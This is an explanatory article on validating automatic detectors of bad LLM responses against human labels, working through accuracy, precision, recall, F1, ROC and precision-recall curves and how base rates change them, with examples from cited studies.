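# Judging automatic detectors of bad LLM responses against human labels: correlation, accuracy, precision, recall and F1

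## What is being validated: detectors, human labels and the four counts

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, sometimes produce bad responses, such as invented facts, refusals of harmless requests, text that keeps repeating, or output that the program receiving it cannot read. People can read only a small share of what a widely used model writes, so developers and researchers leave most of the checking to detectors, which are programs that flag responses as bad or score their quality. To validate a detector, researchers run it on a labelled set (a collection of responses that people have already judged) and compare its results with the human judgments. They usually report the comparison as a correlation, an accuracy, a precision and recall, or an F1 score. The same detector can score high on one of these measures and much lower on another.

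### Detectors and thresholds

The simplest detectors are rules. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models recognise offensive content, discards blank responses, undecodable strings and incomplete JSON (a text format for structured data) before the main evaluation. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) finds refusals by searching each response for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". Human judges then read the responses, which helps because a response can apologise and still comply. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule to catch responses that collapse into repetition. The rule flags a response if a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs at least three times in a row at the end, or if at least four consecutive lines match after the program removes list markers and standardises capitals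 and spacing. Such a rule's mistakes are easy to trace. In a human audit, it missed eight loops, all with repeating blocks that were longer than 40 tokens or changed slightly between repetitions.

A trained classifier instead learns the distinction from examples. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to read a source document and an answer based on it, and to report whether the answer contains a hallucination, meaning anything the document does not support.

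An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's response. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) used one to find hallucinations in code, such as calls to nonexistent functions in a real software package. On 138 human-labeled responses, the judge found 93% of the hallucinations that people had found, and 89% of its detections were correct.

The three kinds are often alternatives for the same task. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, list keyword search, open-source classifiers and LLM judges as ways to spot refusals. They found that LLM judges worked best on the two chatbots they tested at GovTech Singapore, a government agency, but they advise checking any technique against human annotations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked two of these techniques this way. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus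 on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the responses on which the human annotators disagreed, which were presumably the hard ones. Detectors can also be used in series. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, a trained classifier flags liberally, and an LLM judge then reviews every flag and rejects many of them.

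Some detectors return only a flag. Others return a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues also built a detector of this second type, an LLM judge that checks single claims within an answer. Its score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes, the source supports this claim", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Any claim that scores below the threshold gets a flag. They tried several thresholds on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 were bad according to human annotators:

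| Threshold | Claims flagged | Bad claims among them | Good claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 catches 146 more bad claims but adds 1,119 false alarms, with no change to the model or its scores. A validation result therefore applies only to the threshold used. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, extends the point to the whole instrument, which includes the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. If any of these changes, the old validation no longer strictly applies.

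A pass/fail verdict may be based on a score. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models each verdict as a score on an unreported scale, compared with one cutoff. If every score moves proportionally closer to the cutoff or further from it, no verdict changes, so the verdicts don't show how narrowly a response passed.

### Human labels

Human labels also come in several forms. People may answer yes or no (is this response bad?), rate a response from 1 to 5, give it a continuous score, pick the better of two responses, or name the type of error. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), experts gave each of 900 responses a yes-or-no error label and then sorted the errors into faulty reasoning, ignored instructions, unfaithfulness to the supplied text and wrong factual knowledge.

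Yes-or-no labels are often simplified from more detailed annotations. In RAGTruth, the dataset that Mulakkayala and colleagues used, annotators marked the individual unsupported words and sorted them into four types. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces these marks to one label per response, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked passage, whatever its type. A response with one subtle error therefore gets the same label as a wholly invented one. Preference labels leave out different information, since they record which of two responses is better, but the better one may still be bad.

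The form of the label limits which statistics make sense. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, match five kinds of verdict to statistics, roughly as follows. (F1 combines precision and recall. Cohen's kappa is agreement rescaled so that the agreement expected by chance counts as zero. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall are three correlation coefficients.)

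| Kind of verdict | What Rao and Callison-Burch recommend |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Accuracy, F1, kappa and a single correlation coefficient, since the usual ones coincide here |
| Preference between two responses | State how ties count; after reduction to two outcomes, treat as yes or no |
| Rating, such as 1–5 | Weighted kappa or another measure that respects the order of the grades |
| Continuous score | Pearson, Spearman and Kendall, which answer different questions here |
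| Categories that include "cannot assess" | A multi-class agreement statistic with stated weights, or a stated rule for reducing to two classes |

Researchers can convert one form into another, but each conversion involves choices. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) compared continuous scores from GPT-5 with human labels of "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect" on 40 answers. The raw scores gave a Pearson correlation of 0.721 and a Spearman correlation of 0.752. To compute a weighted kappa, the study first cut the scores into three classes at 0.25 and 0.75. The kappa was 0.702, but other cut points would have given a different value. All three figures exclude the answers that the human auditor marked as uncertain.

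### The four counts

With yes-or-no labels and a fixed threshold, every response falls into one of four groups. For example, people label 1,000 responses and judge 50 of them to be bad. A detector flags 78 of the 1,000, and 40 of those are bad.

| | People: bad | People: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: flagged | 40 true positives (TP) | 38 false positives (FP) | 78 |
| Detector: not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 912 true negatives (TN) | 922 |
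| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

"Positive" refers to the class that the detector is looking for, here the bad responses, so a true positive is bad news correctly reported. The following quantities come straight from the table:

- The base rate, written π, is the share of responses that are bad: 50/1,000 = 0.05.
- The flagged rate is the share that the detector flags: 78/1,000 = 0.078.
- Recall is the share of bad responses that get a flag: TP/(TP + FN) = 40/50 = 0.80.
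- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad: TP/(TP + FP) = 40/78 ≈ 0.51.
- Specificity is the share of good responses that the detector leaves alone: TN/(TN + FP) = 912/950 = 0.96. One minus specificity, here 0.04, is the false-positive rate.

Recall and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table, so each covers only responses that people put in the same class. Precision is calculated from a row, which mixes the two classes, so it depends on the share of responses that are bad. For example, the trained classifier of Mulakkayala and colleagues had 740 true positives, 176 false positives, 203 false negatives and 1,581 true negatives on 2,700 responses. Its recall of 0.78 is slightly lower than that of the detector in the example, and its specificity of 0.90 is clearly lower. Its precision of 0.81 is still far higher, because a larger share of the responses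 in its labelled set, 35%, were bad.

A base rate of 5% is realistic. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that the rate of hallucinated responses on the question-answering part of RAGTruth ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model, both released in 2023.

The four counts also show whether a detector flags too many responses or too few. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tested a detector of abstentions, responses in which a model declines to commit to an answer. The detector flagged 43 of 100 responses, while the human majority labeled 33 as abstentions. It made 13 false positives and 3 false negatives, so its labels matched the human majority's on 84 responses. The number of matches doesn't show the direction of the errors, since it would also be 84 with 3 false positives and 13 false negatives.

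Readers have to check which class a study treats as positive, because precision and recall depend on it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade 292 proposed ways to reconcile clashing edits to a program. It reports a precision of 100% and a recall of 64.6%, with acceptable proposals as the positive class. These figures and the reported accuracy of 78.1% imply that the judge accepted 117 of the 181 acceptable proposals and none of the 111 bad ones. If the bad proposals are the positive class instead, the same judge has a recall of 100% and a precision of 63%.

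How the labelled set is chosen also matters. The audit by Lazaridis and colleagues covered 81 outputs, with 36 true positives, 5 false positives, 8 false negatives and 32 true negatives. They chose the outputs partly based on the detector's results, and they warn that the sample can't be used to estimate how common loops are. The recall of 0.82 calls for the same caution, because a sample with more unflagged outputs would probably have contained more missed loops.

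### What published validations report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and recorded the kind of verdict and the statistics in each. They classified eleven as dealing mainly with graded scores, seven with preferences, three with yes-or-no verdicts, two with panels of several judges and one with a mixture of categories and grades.

Papers on graded scores report correlations, often two or three kinds. FLASK, which rates responses from 1 to 5 on separate skills, reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Papers on preferences mostly report agreement, accuracy or win rates. Papers on yes-or-no judgments vary more in what they report. CheckEval has its judge answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, but it adds up the answers to get ratings and reports correlations for those. JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of many datasets, comes closest to what the two authors recommend, with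 Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman for grades.

Some papers exclude ties, refusals, invalid outputs and verdicts of "not enough information", while others fold them into a regular label. Almost none present this as a deliberate choice, though MT-Bench is an exception and reports agreement both with and without ties. The choice can change the results a great deal. Suppose the detector in the example had returned unreadable output on the 10 bad responses it missed. Its recall would be 0.80 if its developers counted these as unflagged, but 1.00 if they dropped them as invalid.

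All 24 papers date from 2023 to 2025. Most are about grading general quality, and few are about finding errors. The practice of validating a judge by correlation seems to come from quality grading. Correlation is much less obviously suited to a detector that has to pick out 50 bad responses from 1,000.

### What a validation is for

The right statistic depends on how the detector will be used. One use is to catch individual bad responses so that a person or a program can block, repair or re-read them. Each type of error then has its own consequences. Mulakkayala and colleagues passed every flagged answer to an automatic repair step. The 203 hallucinated answers that the classifier missed went out unrepaired, and the repair step edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Recall and precision at the threshold in use measure these two types of error directly.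 Kamoi and colleagues argue that rankings and rating scales, though useful for comparing whole systems, do not suit the task of catching individual bad responses.

A developer may only need to pick the best of ten responses or the better of two models. Only the order matters then, so a judge that scores every response one point too high can still rank them perfectly. Ranking systems is easier than ranking single responses because some of the errors average out. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared automatic scores for long research reports with expert judgements, using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated. In two comparisons, tau-b was 0.40 and 0.60 for whole systems, and 0.25 and 0.36 for single reports. The system-level values rest on at most 15 pairs because the pool held only six systems.

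Researchers also use detectors to estimate how often a model fails. *MAM-AI* used its two-stage detector to report a hallucination rate over 2,989 answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, treat comparing these rates between models as the main purpose of an LLM judge, and choose their statistic for that purpose. A detector that works well for one use may not work well for another. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests separately whether a method that estimates averages better also ranks systems better.

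The flagged rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate. In the example, the detector flags 7.8% of the responses, but only 5% are bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both correct for this with error rates measured on a small human-labelled set. Sometimes false positives and false negatives roughly cancel without any correction. The classifier of Mulakkayala and colleagues got 379 of 2,700 responses wrong and still flagged 33.9% of them, against a true rate of 34.9%. They cancelled only because the base rate happened to be suitable. With the same recall and specificity, the classifier would flag about 13% of responses from a model that fails 5% of the time.

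## Accuracy, precision and recall when bad responses are rare

Accuracy is the share of responses on which a detector matches the human labels, or (TP + TN) divided by the number of responses. The detector in the example matches the labels on 40 bad responses and 912 good ones, so its accuracy on the 1,000 responses is 0.952. A program that never flags anything matches the labels on all 950 good responses and has an accuracy of 0.950, although it finds none of the 50 bad ones.

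### Why accuracy barely registers the bad responses

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy as a weighted mean of recall and specificity:

accuracy = recall·π + specificity·(1 − π)

At a base rate of 5%, accuracy equals 0.05 × recall + 0.95 × specificity. Compared with the program that never flags, the detector gains 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 in accuracy by catching 80% of the bad responses and loses 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 by flagging 4% of the good ones. In 1,000 responses, that is 40 true positives and 38 false positives, so the detector's accuracy is only 0.002 higher.

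A detector is more accurate than a program that never flags anything only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means its precision is above one half. Detectors that people might want to use can fail this test. Collot and colleagues compare two LLM judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a safety policy. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Their accuracies are 0.85 and 0.90, both below the never-flagging program's 0.92.

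Accuracy is more informative when the two classes are about equally common. At a base rate of 50%, the never-flag program scores 0.50, and the detector in the example would score 0.88. Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable for pairwise preferences for this reason. If the two responses appear in random order, "the first is better" is right about half the time, so a judge that always picks the first scores about 0.50. For other labelled sets, accuracy should be reported with the base rate, because always giving the more common label scores the larger of π and 1 − π.

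Even when good and bad responses are equally common, accuracy gives a missed bad response the same weight as a false alarm, although one is often more serious than the other.

### Precision as a function of the base rate

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate (FPR), precision depends on the base rate, and the four counts show by how much. Out of N responses, πN are bad, and the detector flags recall·πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are good, and the detector flags FPR·(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

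precision = recall·π / (recall·π + FPR·(1 − π))

The odds version is easier to work out mentally. The odds that a flagged response is bad equal the odds that any response is bad, multiplied by recall/FPR. For the detector in the example, recall/FPR is 0.80/0.04 = 20. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that any response is bad are 1 to 19, so the odds that a flagged response is bad are 20 to 19, slightly better than even.

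Here is the same detector on 10,000 responses at four base rates:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 800 | 360 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 80 | 396 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rises down the table while precision falls sharply. The detector is the same in every row, but there are fewer bad responses to find and more good ones to flag by mistake.

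When bad responses are rare, reducing false positives helps precision much more than finding the last few bad responses. At a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would only raise precision from 0.17 to 0.20, while halving the false-positive rate from 0.04 to 0.02 would raise it to 0.29. The detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 good responses to reach a precision of 0.90 with a recall of 0.80. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested safety classifiers on users' medical queries rather than on models' answers. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. If 1% of queries were harmful, their precisions would be about 0.13 and 0.43.

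### Precision quoted from an enriched labelled set

Developers often add extra bad responses to a labelled set because a random sample would contain too few to learn much from. This is sensible for measuring recall, but the precision from the enriched set is misleading when quoted as the precision to expect in use. The detector in the example would have a precision of 0.95 on a balanced set. A user whose model fails 1% of the time would then expect one in twenty flags to be a false alarm, when in fact about five in six would be.

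*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this error with one detector on three pools of data about economic announcements, in which target cases made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the data. Precision was 1.000 on the first pool, which had no negative cases and so no possible false positives, and 0.910 on the second. Someone who treated precision as a fixed property of the detector would have averaged these scores and expected about 0.955 on the third pool. The formula predicted 0.177, and the measured value was 0.183.

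Hallucinated citations are fairly rare in practice but common in benchmarks, which makes them a good case for recomputing published results. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models and other programs on bibliography entries, 54.2% of which were hallucinated in the main test. The recall and false-positive rates below come from the paper, and the formula gives the two precision columns.

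| Detector | Recall | FPR | Precision at 54.2% bad | Precision at 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Database checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

GPT-5.1 has a precision of 0.71, but at a 2% base rate, 24 of every 25 flags would be false. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate, rather than recall, limits the use of these detectors. They treat the database checker's result in the last row as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

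I would guess 2% is generous.

Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. A paper usually has dozens of references, so probably far fewer than 1% of the references were fabricated. If 0.1% were fabricated, even the best row in the table would have a precision of about 0.03.

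Mulakkayala and colleagues' trained classifier detected hallucinated answers with a precision of 0.81 when 35% of answers were hallucinated. By the same calculation, its precision would drop to about 0.29 for a model that hallucinates in 5% of its answers.

Enriched test sets are also standard in neighbouring fields. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of programs that look for attacks or anomalies in AI agents' recorded actions. In test sets with both normal and abnormal records, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

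All these recomputed values assume that recall and the false-positive rate carry over to the new data, which may not be true. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector with a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved this precision between 0.039 and 0.117. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that fine-tuned hallucination detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. One detector, trained on a set in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, flagged too much when hallucinations were scarce. For such a detector, the formula would give too high a precision. The recomputed figure is still a much better estimate than the precision from the enriched set, but measuring precision on a random sample of real responses is better than either.

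### Workload, missed failures and the choice of positive class

Precision is the fraction of flagged responses that are actually bad. Its inverse is the number of flags a reviewer reads per bad response found. For the detector in the example, this is about two when 5% of responses are bad and six when 1% are. The reviewer's total workload depends on the fraction of all responses that are flagged.

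If its recall stays at 80%, the detector misses 20% of the bad responses at any base rate. A user may care more about the share of bad responses among those that reach them. If reviewers remove every bad response that the detector flags, 10 of the remaining 960 are bad, or about 1%.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a case in which the better detector depends on which of these two questions is asked. They tested detectors on 1,161 authentic peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained claims that the paper did not support. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model caught all 20, but it flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was about 0.07. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which implies 17 correct flags and about 3 false ones. An editor with little time would prefer Claude, but one who must catch every unsupported claim might accept reading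 272 reviews instead of 1,161.

How low a precision is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Suppose a developer applies the same ratio to the example detector at a base rate of 1%, counting nine false alarms as equal to one missed bad response. The 396 false alarms are then as bad as 44 misses, but the detector catches 80 bad responses, so it is worth using. Accuracy gives false alarms and misses equal weight, which is why never flagging has the higher accuracy here.

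If a study treats the good responses as the positive class, precision in the example changes from 0.51 to 912/922 = 0.99, the share of unflagged responses that are good. This 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of all the responses are good. Collot and colleagues point out that recall changes more simply when the classes are swapped. Recall for good responses is the specificity, 0.96, so recall and specificity together give the same two numbers whichever class is positive.

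### Curves over all thresholds

If a detector returns scores, researchers can plot its performance at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

The counts for the claim-checking judge of Mulakkayala and colleagues give three points on each curve:

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision |
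|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad response gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

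Average precision is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. When no scores are tied, we can compute it by ranking the responses from worst score to best, calculating the precision among the responses down to and including each bad one, and averaging these values. A perfect ranking again gives 1, but random scores give about π.

When bad responses become rarer, average precision can fall sharply while AUC stays the same. Suppose two of ten responses are bad, and a detector ranks them second and fourth. Pairing each bad response with each of the eight good ones gives 16 pairs. The detector orders 7 + 6 = 13 of them correctly, so AUC is 0.81. Precision is 1/2 at the first bad response and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.50. If each good response is replaced with ten that get nearly the same score, the detector orders 130 of 160 pairs correctly, and AUC is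 still 0.81. But the bad responses drop to ranks 11 and 22, and average precision falls to 0.09.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows the same effect on a larger scale. Average precision was 0.918 with 100 positive and 100 negative cases, but 0.463 with nineteen times as many negatives (a 5% base rate). The ROC curve stayed the same. However, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any base rate.

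Average precision is therefore hard to compare between labelled sets. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, has a hallucination rate of 2.5% in one domain, 74% in another and 93% in a third. An average precision of 0.74 would be excellent in the first domain, no better than chance in the second and worse than chance in the third.

### The dispute over which curve suits rare classes

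Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves when the positive class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for them in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve, with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, there were 160 false positives in the first setting and 1,600 in the second. The ROC curve looked identical in both settings, but precision at that point fell from about 75% to 25%.

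Their second argument concerns the top of the ranking. Two of the simulated classifiers had the same AUC of 0.8, but the precision-recall curve clearly showed that one placed many more positives among its highest scores. They also tested programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. The choice of statistic can therefore change which detector ranks higher.

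McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the inference from rarity to the precision-recall area. Their first theorem puts the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each bad response in turn, and note the false-positive rate and the flagged rate there. Then:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (FPR / flagged rate)

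For a fixed labelled set, the two measures differ only in that one divides by the flagged rate. The flagged rate is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight.

In the ten-response list, moving the first bad response from rank 2 to rank 1 corrects one mistake, and moving the second from rank 4 to rank 3 corrects another. Either correction raises AUC by 1/16, but the first raises average precision from 0.50 to 0.75, while the second raises it only to 0.58. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any neighbouring pair in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount, but raises average precision more when the pair is nearer the top of the list.

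They conclude that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used. If false positives do serious harm and people will act only on the highest-scored responses, the precision-recall area puts more weight on the right improvements. If missed cases do serious harm, they prefer AUC, because the bad responses that the detector rated as unlikely to be bad matter most. They also prefer AUC when nobody knows yet how harmful each kind of error is. This seems right to me for detectors of bad responses.

 

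A team that can read only 50 flagged responses a day needs high precision among the responses the detector scores highest, but a team looking for rare, dangerous medical advice needs to find the cases that the detector scores as nearly harmless.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that selecting models by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups in which positives are rarer. In their simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. Selecting by precision-recall area mainly improved the ranking in the first group, and in one version of the experiment it worsened the ranking in the second. Selecting by AUC improved both rankings. Their results on real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar base rates and clearer when the rates differed more. The same problem could presumably affect a detector of bad responses if most failures came from one language or topic.

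They also searched over 1.5 million papers to trace how the usual advice spread, and found 424 that claim the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) respond to Saito and Rehmsmeier. They found in simulations that AUC ranked three classifiers consistently whether positives made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. They accept that the full AUC can hide differences at the top of the ranking. Their remedy is a partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 0.1 and still does not depend on the base rate.

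Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUC (or AUROC), writing that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". But they reject partial AUC, because the tolerable false-positive rate depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is. They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

The disagreement has continued. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the usual advice to prefer precision-recall curves, and Ventura and colleagues (2026) argue that AUC is limited in how well it reflects clinically meaningful performance on imbalanced data. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) reports average precision together with recall at fixed false-positive rates instead of AUC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) favours neither AUC nor the area under the precision-recall curve, because neither shows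 how many false alarms a detector will raise in use.

Much of the dispute comes from using one number to measure both how well a detector separates bad responses from good ones and what share of its flags are correct. AUC measures the first, and critics are right that it reveals little about the second. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues with a precision of 0.076 had an AUC of 0.879. Average precision better reflects the share of correct flags, but only at the base rate of the labelled set, which often has a higher proportion of bad responses than real use. Once a developer has chosen a threshold, recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold are more useful than AUC or average precision, because the developer can use them to calculate precision at any base rate.

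Researchers who haven't yet chosen a threshold can still recompute average precision for the base rate they expect. Richardson and colleagues found that simple corrections, such as subtracting the chance level or dividing by it, fail. Abbasi and colleagues instead use the scores to apply the precision formula at every threshold with the chosen base rate, then average the results. They report this average for attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

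## The F1 score and the different numbers reported under that name

At a fixed threshold, a detector still has two numbers to report, and one detector often has the better precision while its rival has the better recall. Researchers who want a single number usually turn to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The detector in the running example has 40 true positives, 38 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its F1 is 80/128 = 0.625. The denominator is the number of flagged responses (78) plus the number of bad responses (50).

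F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A detector with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.55.

### What the formula leaves out

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the 50 bad responses had come with only 38 good ones, and the detector had wrongly flagged all 38, its F1 would still be 0.625 and its specificity would be zero. F1 would also be 0.625 if the same 38 false alarms had come from 9,950 good responses, a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

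F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, so swapping their counts doesn't change the score. A detector with 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 38 false negatives also scores 0.625. Four in five of its flags are correct, but it misses almost half of the bad responses, so a reviewer would use it quite differently from the detector in the example.

F1 alone doesn't show whether a judge is strict or lenient, and current models differ in this respect. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against written criteria. The models' sets of mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, even where their overall scores were similar. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

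F1 also depends on which class is positive. With good responses as the positive class, the detector in the example has 912 true positives and the same 48 mistakes, so its F1 rises to 1,824/1,872 = 0.974. A program that never flags anything has an F1 of 1,900/1,950, which is exactly equal, so this version of F1 shows no benefit from using the detector.

### Seven numbers for one detector

Authors can combine the two classes in several ways, and they often call the result "F1" without saying which they used. The table gives seven values that could be reported as F1 for the 1,000 responses in the example, along with the scores of two programs whose output doesn't depend on the response.

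| Number | The detector | Never flagging | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, bad responses positive | 0.625 | 0 | 0.095 |
| F1, good responses positive | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0 |
| Macro-F1, average of the two F1 scores | 0.800 | 0.487 | 0.048 |
| Macro-F1, from averaged precision and averaged recall | 0.810 | 0.487 | 0.048 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| F1 weighted by class size | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.005 |
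| Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 0.873 | 0 | 0 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions on both classes before applying the formula. Every correct verdict then counts as a true positive for its own class, and every mistake counts as a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. Micro-F1 is therefore 2 × 952 / (2 × 952 + 48 + 48) = 0.952, which equals the accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that the two are equal for any number of classes. Collot and colleagues, however, use "micro average F1" as another name for the F1 of the positive class alone, which is 0.625 here.

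Weighted F1 averages the two class scores in proportion to class size, so good responses get 95% of the weight in the example. Opitz sees no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and shows that an extra mistake can raise it. A detector that leaves 60 bad and 40 good responses unflagged has a weighted F1 of 0.2286. Adding one good response that the detector wrongly flags raises the score to 0.2303, because the good class now has slightly more weight.

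Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model*, the documentation for a service that compares LLM judges with human ratings, calls this weighted formula the "balanced f1 score". The same page defines "balanced accuracy" as the unweighted average of recall and specificity. The two classes therefore count equally in balanced accuracy but in proportion to their size in balanced F1. For the detector in the example, the formulas give a balanced F1 of 0.957 and a balanced accuracy of 0.88.

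In medical benchmarks, "balanced F1" instead means macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. In HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, an LLM grader decides whether a response meets each of a list of written criteria. To validate the grader, researchers compare its verdicts with those of physicians and report macro-F1 across the classes "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) and the *HealthBench* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government library of evaluations, call this score macro-F1, while *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, calls it "balanced F1". In the running example, the two measures called "balanced F1" are 0.80 and 0.957.

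*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used macro-F1 as its main measure because fewer criteria were met than unmet, so accuracy would mostly have reflected the unmet ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) points out that macro-F1 is also symmetric. When two physicians label the same items, the score is the same whichever physician's labels are treated as the truth, because swapping them only exchanges false positives and false negatives.

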